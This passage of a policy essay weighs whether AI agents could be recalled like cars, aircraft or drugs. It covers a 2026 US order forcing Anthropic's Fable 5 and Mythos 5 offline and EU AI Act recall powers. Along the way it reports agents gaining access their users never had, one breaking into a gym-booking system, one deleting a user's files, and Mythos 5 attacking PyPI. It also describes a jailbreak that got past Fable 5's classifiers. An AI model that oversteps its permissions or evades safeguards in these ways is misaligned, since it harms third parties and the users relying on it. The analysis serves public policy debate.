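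NHTSA found Autopilot defective because it took over much of the driving but did little to check that the driver was paying attention. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier. Rival systems let drivers nudge the wheel without switching off the automated steering, and their names used words such as "assist", which implied a shared task, whereas "Autopilot" suggested that the car drove itself.

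The agency reached this finding without a reliable crash rate. Tesla's cars generally sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in just 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA relied instead on the circumstances of individual crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible. This weakens one of the better arguments against recalling agents, which is that nobody knows how often they fail. A regulator can do without a failure rate if it has hundreds of well-documented failures in ordinary use, but it has no comparable record for agents that customers are using.

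Tesla disagreed with the analysis but chose a recall to close the matter. The update made the warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer, the steering feature. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the rules would eventually lose access to it. The cars stayed on the road throughout, and Autopilot remained available. Under American vehicle law, a "recall" means notifying owners and offering a free repair, and most owners keep driving until the repair is done.

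NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024) and opened another the same day into whether the repair had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes and notes that part of the remedy was opt-in and easy for drivers to reverse. So the 98.8% is the share of cars that received the update, whether or not it made them safe.

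### Driverless cars at Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which dragged her forward.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars with nobody at the wheel. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds findings that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before it could apply for the permits again, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety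 driver.

Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension and then filed a recall covering the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had also written an update that would have kept the car still, but the driverless service never resumed. Cruise had gone out of business by January 2025, when NHTSA closed its inquiry in *Automated Driving System* (2025).

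Cruise or its parent owned every car, so it had no customers to notify and could stop the fleet at once. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is in much the same position. The regulator's position is very different, because nobody needs a permit to sell an agent. California could act in three weeks because Cruise needed a permit to be on the road, and the company had to earn the permit back. NHTSA, which must show a defect, spent 28 months on Autopilot. Suspending agents as quickly as California suspended Cruise would therefore require a licensing law.

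A later recall, at Alphabet's Waymo, looks more like the trouble with agents, because the fault grew out of behavior the company wanted. Waymo programs its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking a stopped school bus and drove past it while its red lights were flashing. Engineers traced the cause in October, and a fix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 2 December, when every car already had the update, Waymo decided to hold a recall. No car had hit anyone, and the only known consequences were 12 traffic citations.

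The fix does not seem to have worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo declared the repair complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026, about two months after the update. Waymo had a specific explanation of the fault and complete control of the fleet, and the rule about school buses is about as clear as traffic rules get. Developers of agents have neither a specific explanation of the faults nor so clear a rule, and they have complete control only over the models they host.

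### Grounding the 737 MAX

Marcus wants agents taken out of use until their makers have repaired them. An aircraft grounding is a closer precedent for that than most car recalls.

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to address the flight-control software. The planes kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing another 157 people. Regulators in dozens of countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA, which had been vouching for the plane's safety, grounded it on 13 March.

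The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), grounded the planes without claiming to know the cause or specifying a repair. It relied on wreckage and satellite data that showed similarities between the flights and raised "the possibility of a shared cause". The grounding would last until the FAA decided that it was no longer necessary to meet an emergency. Boeing could still make test flights without passengers, so in the terms used for AI, this was a deployment pause with research continuing.

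Investigators then found that software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high, had acted on false readings on both flights. Each time the pilots corrected the aircraft and released the trim switch, the software reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The pushes added up until the pilots could no longer counter them by pulling back on the controls. Boeing's new version compares two sensors, acts once per event and stops while the pilots still have enough control to overcome it.

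FAA (2020) lists seven safety issues, each with the correction it required. Some had little to do with MCAS itself, such as an alert that worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, and a remote possibility of failure in the flight computer that turned up during the review. More than 40 staff spent over 60,000 hours on the work. The grounding ended on 18 November 2020. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, described the 20-month grounding as the longest of any jetliner in US history. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) still required operators to make the corrections on each existing American aircraft before it flew again, and to retrain their pilots.

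This case gives considerable support to people who want agents recalled, because the authority acted on a suspicion, with no repair in sight, and worked out the conditions for return afterwards. Marcus's failure to define "fixed" is therefore less damaging than it first appears, at least at the start of a recall. The case is also a warning against half measures, since the revised procedure was in force when the second aircraft crashed.

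Opponents of a recall or pause can answer that 346 people had died before the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, and that no agent incident comes anywhere near that. This is a serious answer, but regulators don't always wait for deaths. The last new aircraft type the FAA had grounded before the MAX was the Boeing 787, in 2013, after a series of battery fires that killed no one.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that the FAA could check the repaired aircraft against certification rules that predated the crashes. It also had flight recorders, and engineers could trace every command the software gave. Boeing could show that MCAS now activates only once per event. No developer can yet show in that way that a model will give up when a task turns out to be impossible.

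### A drug that came back unchanged

The FAA did not have to weigh what passengers would lose, because airlines could fly other aircraft. Suspending a medicine means weighing the benefit patients would lose. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that Biogen and Elan sold as Tysabri, cut relapses by about two-thirds in its main trial. In February 2005, three months after the drug's approval, the companies suspended sales because patients in trials had developed a rare brain infection. Investigators confirmed three cases, two of them fatal, and put the risk at about one in 1,000 patients over 18 months of treatment.

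The US Food and Drug Administration let the drug return in June 2006, although nobody had found a way to remove the risk. The drug was mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed, and it came back under a programme that registers every patient and prescriber and requires regular checks for signs of the infection.

The Tysabri precedent suggests that agents could return for some users and some tasks before anyone has fixed the underlying fault. It also shows that a suspension can be useful before the failure rate is known, because the pause gave investigators time to work it out. But the patients who took Tysabri stood to benefit from it and could consent to the risk. Hugging Face and Services Australia gained nothing from the agents that got into their systems, and nobody asked for their consent. Risk-benefit reasoning is harder to defend when one group benefits and another is harmed,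 and a regulator who relied on it would have to count the harm to outsiders in full.

### AI products that have already left the market

Companies and authorities have taken AI products out of use several times, mostly in narrower cases than the one Marcus has in mind. Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after meeting a list of demands, such as giving users clearer information about how it processed their data and ways to exercise their rights over it. The list set clear conditions for ending the block, and OpenAI could meet the main ones by changing the service around the model, without changing how the model behaved when unmonitored.

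In November 2025 the toymaker FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, a teddy bear that used an OpenAI model to talk. Testers from the American consumer group PIRG had found that it would tell them where to find knives and matches and would discuss sexual fetishes. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, based on its own safety review. OpenAI's action matters for agents because it shows that a developer that hosts a model can disable other companies' products. The bear's quick return is less encouraging, because no outside body had to agree that the fault was fixed.

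General-purpose models have been through something similar since then, with the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, makes the most developed case for an AI recall in Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026). She writes about companion bots, which simulate friendship or romance. She thinks their missing guardrails and addictive design harm children, and that the bots may also disrupt the development of social skills. Legislators have proposed what they call bans, which meet resistance. Bernstein argues that these bans are really recalls, because they would remove an unsafe product until the maker redesigns it to meet a safety standard.

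She also argues that the power to order recalls would change companies' incentives. Most recalls are voluntary, and in her view the power to compel one matters mainly because companies know it exists. A company that makes its bot safer but less engaging loses users to competitors that do not. If an authority can remove all the unsafe bots, the cautious company is no longer at a disadvantage.

The incentive argument applies easily to agents, since a company that withdrew its own would lose revenue to rivals. The argument about names applies less well. Bernstein writes about one kind of product and mainly one age group, so a redesigned version is fairly easy to picture. She also wants regulators to approve companion bots before sale, which would set the standard a returning product must meet. Nobody has an equivalent standard for agents, so an opponent can use her point against her and argue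 that a recall with no standard to meet is a ban under a more acceptable name.

### What agents share with recalled products

Tesla reported that 100% of its cars had the Autopilot defect, although only 467 relevant crashes had been found among two million vehicles. Every car had the same weak checks, and whether they led to a crash depended on the driver and the road. Copies of an AI model are also identical, so the case for a recall is stronger than for a product with a bad batch, where most owners are unaffected. But whoever orders a recall would need to show that the safeguards in the finished agent don't stop the fault.

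Hosting strengthens the case for recall because a developer can switch an agent off in minutes and back on just as fast, so an authority that acts too early does less lasting damage than one that grounds hundreds of aircraft. It also weakens the case because the developer can repair a hosted agent in minutes, and regulators have usually let products stay in use when repair is that easy. Autopilot stayed in use, and Waymo's cars kept driving while the company sent out the school-bus fix. Advocates of withdrawing agents therefore have to explain why a patch wouldn't be enough. Their best evidence is probably that Waymo's cars continued to commit violations after all of them had received the fix.

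### Where the comparison strains

No developer has a known repair for the fault in the models, but a product can be recalled without one. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and carry on at speed. It had no remedy yet, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The lack of a repair arguably makes a recall more urgent, since customers would otherwise go on using a faulty product with no date for a fix, but it weakens the claim that the recall would be temporary. Waymo's response also suggests a narrower option. It took its cars off only the roads where the fault was dangerous, and a developer could likewise cut off an agent's access to the open internet while leaving it to work on a customer's own files.

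Both legal tests are harder to apply to an agent with a browser, which has no single intended use, than to a brake, whose failure is easy to recognize. Under risk-utility, a court or regulator would have to add up the benefits of thousands of different uses, most of them harmless, and the total might well exceed the harm. That weakens the case for recalling an agent for all uses at once, but it doesn't excuse the makers. Tesla could say it had designed Autosteer for highways with controlled access, and NHTSA still faulted it for leaving drivers free to misuse the system. A company that sells an agent for whatever the customer wants has an even weaker claim that a customer used it wrongly.

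The lack of an agreed standard of safe conduct is, I think, a more serious obstacle, although it matters less for the gravest cases.

Breaking into a stranger's server is wrong by any standard, and computer-crime law already forbids people to do it. Reasonable people could disagree about milder cases, such as whether an agent that finds a way to get public data for free should collect it when a local government charges for it. NHTSA could compare Tesla with its rivals to show that it was an outlier, but that method fails for AI agents when every leading developer has disclosed similar problems.

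A company can be at fault even when the rest of its industry does the same thing. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying reliable radios, although few tugs had them at the time. The tugs had lost barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them about. But the court could name the missing safeguard, and radios were cheap and easy to buy. The case for recalling AI agents is weaker because there is no standard for them to meet. This matters most when a developer wants to return a recalled agent to use, because the developer has no way to show that it has met the requirements.

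How much harm an agent can do depends on the permissions its user grants, whereas a bad brake is dangerous whoever owns the car. Opponents of a recall can therefore reasonably blame the harm on careless customers. The Autopilot case weakens this argument, because the defect there was that the controls did not prevent foreseeable misuse, and it is foreseeable that people will give an agent more access than it needs. A default requiring confirmation before any deletion would have saved Tassos M's files.

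The permissions that users grant explain only some of the incidents, however. Tassos M had given his agent the access it used to do the damage. But nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face, and the man in Australia had asked only for a gym class. Narrower permissions reduce the first kind of harm but do much less to prevent the second, in which the agent gains access that its user never had.

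## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. Customers could run Fable 5 in Claude Code and other agents, so the withdrawal is the closest thing so far to the recall Marcus wants. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it a recall, apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. Legally, though, the order was a requirement to obtain an export licence, and no official found the models defective.

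### From launch to shutdown

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request, sent risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

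Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of Chinese ties. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So the bypass that set off the order may not have been the only reason for it.

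Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass while testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. The bypass was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

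Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21pm. Anthropic posted a suspension notice, apparently at 8:50pm Washington time, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). By about 10pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived, users had lost access to Fable 5.

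### Why an order about foreigners shut everyone out

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He did not forbid Americans to use the models.

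Lutnick's terms also covered foreign persons inside the United States, so blocking users abroad would not have satisfied them. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A Canadian on a work visa in Seattle therefore needed a licence, just as a company in Toronto did. Anthropic's own foreign staff needed one too, and some of them would presumably have worked on the repair.

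Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the only safe way to comply was to cut off every user.

A regulator who wanted to recall agents from only some people would face the same difficulty. If an order covered only consumers, or only users in one state, a developer that couldn't identify them would have to shut the agent down for everyone. Orders that name the permitted customers are easier to follow, and Lutnick's next letter took that form.

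### The reason and the evidence

Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. Lutnick gave no facts to support the claim. The jailbreak explanation came from Anthropic, which was partly guessing, and from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar.

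According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides found the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or pull the model. Sacks says that "Dario refused" and that the government then issued the order reluctantly. His main argument, quoted in New Kerala (2026), is that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could not consistently call a way into that weapon a minor matter.

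Anthropic replied the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fuller account on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding look somewhat worse. But every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

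Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the researchers had asked only what a normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The government has a better argument than its critics usually allow. Fable 5 was Mythos with added safeguards, and outsiders had found a way around them within days of the launch. If there was one way around them, there were probably others, and someone who found a more serious one would have access to the most capable hacking model on the market. An official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that the flaws outsiders found were trivial. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the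 order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

This argument is about what might happen next, though, and nobody has shown that the Amazon technique enabled anything a weaker model couldn't do. Anthropic has the stronger case on that factual question, but the comparison tests are its own, and Moussouris got the report from the company.

### The legal argument

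Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power in the export regulations that covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries.

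Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority at least plausible on its face. It would most clearly cover a control on a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because they are technology in the ordinary sense. But an ordinary user never receives the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein suggests that a dangerous answer might also count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.

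It is unclear whether letting someone use a model is an export, because no copy of the model goes anywhere when a person types a question and reads the reply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

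Commerce could respond that access reveals the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though an engineer can work back from them to the source code, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to trigger the rule in the past. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

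Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Even if Commerce's reading is right, it helps advocates of an agent recall less than the speed of the shutdown suggests. Export law is meant to keep technology from reaching the wrong people abroad, so it doesn't address an agent that breaks into an American company's server while working for an American customer.

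### Who should be able to throw the switch

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills now before Congress would try to create such a process. Amodei had called for this kind of power days before the letter arrived, along with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to the procedure and the threshold the government used. It thought a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases from the leading developers.

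In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a critic who has backed AI oversight for years called export control the "least answerable" tool the administration had. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release.

The government could have acted fast and still made its order public and said what evidence it had. Defenders of the order can say that an emergency may require action before a law is passed, and the FAA did ground the 737 MAX on a suspicion. But the FAA published its order with its reasons and applied it to every American operator of the aircraft. Lutnick wrote privately to one company, with which the administration was already feuding.

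On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him what evidence supported the finding, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what criteria would have to be met for the models to return, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted answers by 26 June.

### How customers coped

The shutdown caused fairly little disruption for people using Claude's own apps. New sessions fell back to the user's default model or Opus 4.8, according to Claude Marketplaces, while software that called Fable 5 by name got an error message. Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, a web-hosting company, reported failed requests the next morning and closed the incident two days later. Fable 5 did not return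 for more than two weeks after that, so customers had presumably switched to another model.

They could switch easily because Fable 5 was only three days old and everything they had used the week before still worked. The disruption was worse for the security teams in Project Glasswing. The think tank CEPA argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. Some European politicians took the episode as proof that Europe needed its own AI.

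A recall of all general-purpose agents would leave customers with no earlier product to fall back on. Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage that stopping a chatbot cannot, for example if the agent has cancelled someone's old insurance policy but not yet bought the new one. A sensible order would give agents a few hours to finish their tasks or hand them back, unless the danger was immediate.

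### What it took to get the models back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. That makes sense if the worry was who might get access, since Commerce could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

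Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, by Anthropic's figures, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

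At first, officials reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. The two sides settled for a patch against one known technique and a set of commitments. They set no public test that other companies could try to meet.

The result supports arguments both for and against recalling agents. As with the 737 MAX, the authority acted before anyone had defined "fixed", and the models still came back, after 18 days. But the case also shows that if nobody sets the standard in advance, a recall might end in a private bargain whose terms depend on how badly each side wants to end it. Both sides wanted a quick end here, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the administration had reason to worry about confidence in American AI.

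### Misuse by people and misconduct by agents

The government feared that people would misuse Fable 5, which is a different concern from Marcus's fear of what agents do without being asked. A month after the controls ended, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked PyPI. Officials and company engineers had just spent more than two weeks arguing over the model, but none of the reported conditions for its return required testing how it behaves when it can't complete a task honestly.

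The safeguards for the two problems overlap. Fable 5's filters did well against Anthropic's replayed breaches because a filter that detects an attack can stop it whether a user or the model initiated it. Such filters would do little to stop an agent from submitting a real government form by mistake or deleting a photographer's files, since neither looks like hacking.

The order also applied only to Anthropic, which complied within hours. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which showed that officials could influence a second developer without a formal order. The order to Anthropic did not restrict Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce everything in the Amazon report.

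## Powers regulators already have to order a withdrawal

Lutnick used an export law because no American statute lets an official take an AI model off the market for being unsafe. The European Union has such a law, the AI Act. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to ask a developer to recall a model. American regulators have to rely on older laws on unfair trading and dangerous goods.

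### What the AI Act means by a recall

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. In the Commission's online edition of the amended Act, *Article 3* defines recalling an AI system as any measure aimed at its "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use". Because disabling counts, a developer could carry out a recall from its own servers. A withdrawal is any measure aimed at keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

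The Act's definition of a recall leaves some room for argument. It covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and the Act has no separate definition for recalling a model. It also mentions only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for private purposes. Under a literal reading, disabling a private customer's agent would not be a recall, although disabling the same agent at a law firm would. A court would probably read the definition more broadly, since a recall that left out private customers would make little sense.

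### The route for a model

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which roughly means models capable enough to do large-scale damage across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this category. Makers of these models have to assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

If the European Commission suspects that a maker is not complying with the rules, it normally starts with talks. It calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

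The first formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the maker's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It sets the deadline and must warn the company that a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

Next, under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles AI, can evaluate the model if the paperwork is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can hire outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. This power fills a gap. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI had offered access to one of its cyber models, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced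 no access to Mythos.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a systemic risk be reduced only if an evaluation has found "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on recalls requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to all these requests. As written, it could allow the Commission to request a recall on a suspicion, much as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. But the Commission would have to satisfy the courts that the recall was proportionate, meaning that it suited its aim, went no further than necessary and was worth its burden. A recall would be hard to defend if the Commission had not considered something milder, such as asking the developer to supply the model without agent tools. The developer can also offer commitments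 during talks, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

Under *Article 101*, a company that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of sales. A developer determined to keep a profitable model on the market might pay that once, but probably not repeatedly, and it would be defying a regulator it has to deal with for years. Regnier's phrase about recalling models is accurate if it means that the Commission requests the recall and the developer carries it out. These articles also set no total time limit.

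### The route for an agent as a product

The Act also covers finished AI systems, including most agents. Article 79 sets out the ordinary procedure. A national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks toys and appliances, evaluates a system it has reason to think endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country. Other governments and the Commission then usually have three months to object.

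The EU's AI Office now decides whether to order the withdrawal of most of the agents in this debate. Since the Omnibus, Article 75 has made it the only supervisor of most systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Dots and Claude Code fit that description. National authorities generally still supervise narrow agents that retailers build on another company's model. The AI Office must notify national authorities before it recalls a system from their markets, but it doesn't need their consent. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and may wait up to four months for an answer.

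The AI Office is also in charge of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). OpenAI's own agents inside ChatGPT would therefore probably fall under the AI Office on either ground.

The AI Office has stronger powers here than it has against models. Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, lets it open an investigation on reasonable suspicion, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. It also has the powers of a national market surveillance authority. Under the EU's general rules on product checks, these include ordering a recall when a company doesn't correct a fault. Article 75c allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails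 to comply. Even at the maximum rate, the penalties take 60 days to reach three days' turnover, but unlike a single fine they keep growing.

Regulators would have difficulty finding a rule that the agent has broken. The strict requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the purpose its maker intends, such as screening job applicants, and an agent sold for whatever the customer wants may have no such purpose. The EU has also postponed those requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, an ordinary consumer agent mainly has to avoid certain banned practices and let people know that they are dealing with AI. The agent that hacked its way into a gym class may not have broken either rule. Article 79 doesn't cover a system that is dangerous but breaks no rule,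 and the Act's separate provision for that situation covers only high-risk systems.

Regulators can order a recall of agents, but few rules for agents are in force yet. The rules already in force apply to models, and the Commission can only request that a model be recalled. The public complaint process also treats systems and models differently. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that people can complain to the AI Office about systems it supervises, but that the form is not for breaches of model makers' duties.

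### Whether the Act suits agents at all

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act has a more fundamental problem than postponed deadlines. In their view, it relies on assumptions that do not hold for agents: that a system's boundaries can be defined when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each duty belongs to a clearly identifiable company or user.

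They illustrate this with an office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run. Claude lost money the first time because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. With newer models and better oversight, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A regulator who had approved the system based on its performance at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would behave among journalists.

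They also criticise how the EU divides enforcement. National authorities and the AI Office may take too long to decide who should act when they share responsibility for an agent, and both need technical staff that governments struggle to pay for. These critics add that occasional inspections don't equip a regulator to intervene in what an agent is doing.

The Omnibus addresses part of this criticism by putting one office in charge of overseeing agents that developers build on their own models. It doesn't change the oversight of agents that other companies build, for which responsibility is hardest to trace. The argument about shifting risks is also a stronger objection to approval before sale than to recall. A regulator can remove a product that has behaved badly without having predicted how it would behave, but it does need to hear about the behaviour promptly, and so far the Commission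 hasn't.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its powers took effect, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients.

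Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, met the scientific panel on 9 October and soon afterwards announced at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. The office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

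On 6 November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she now wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

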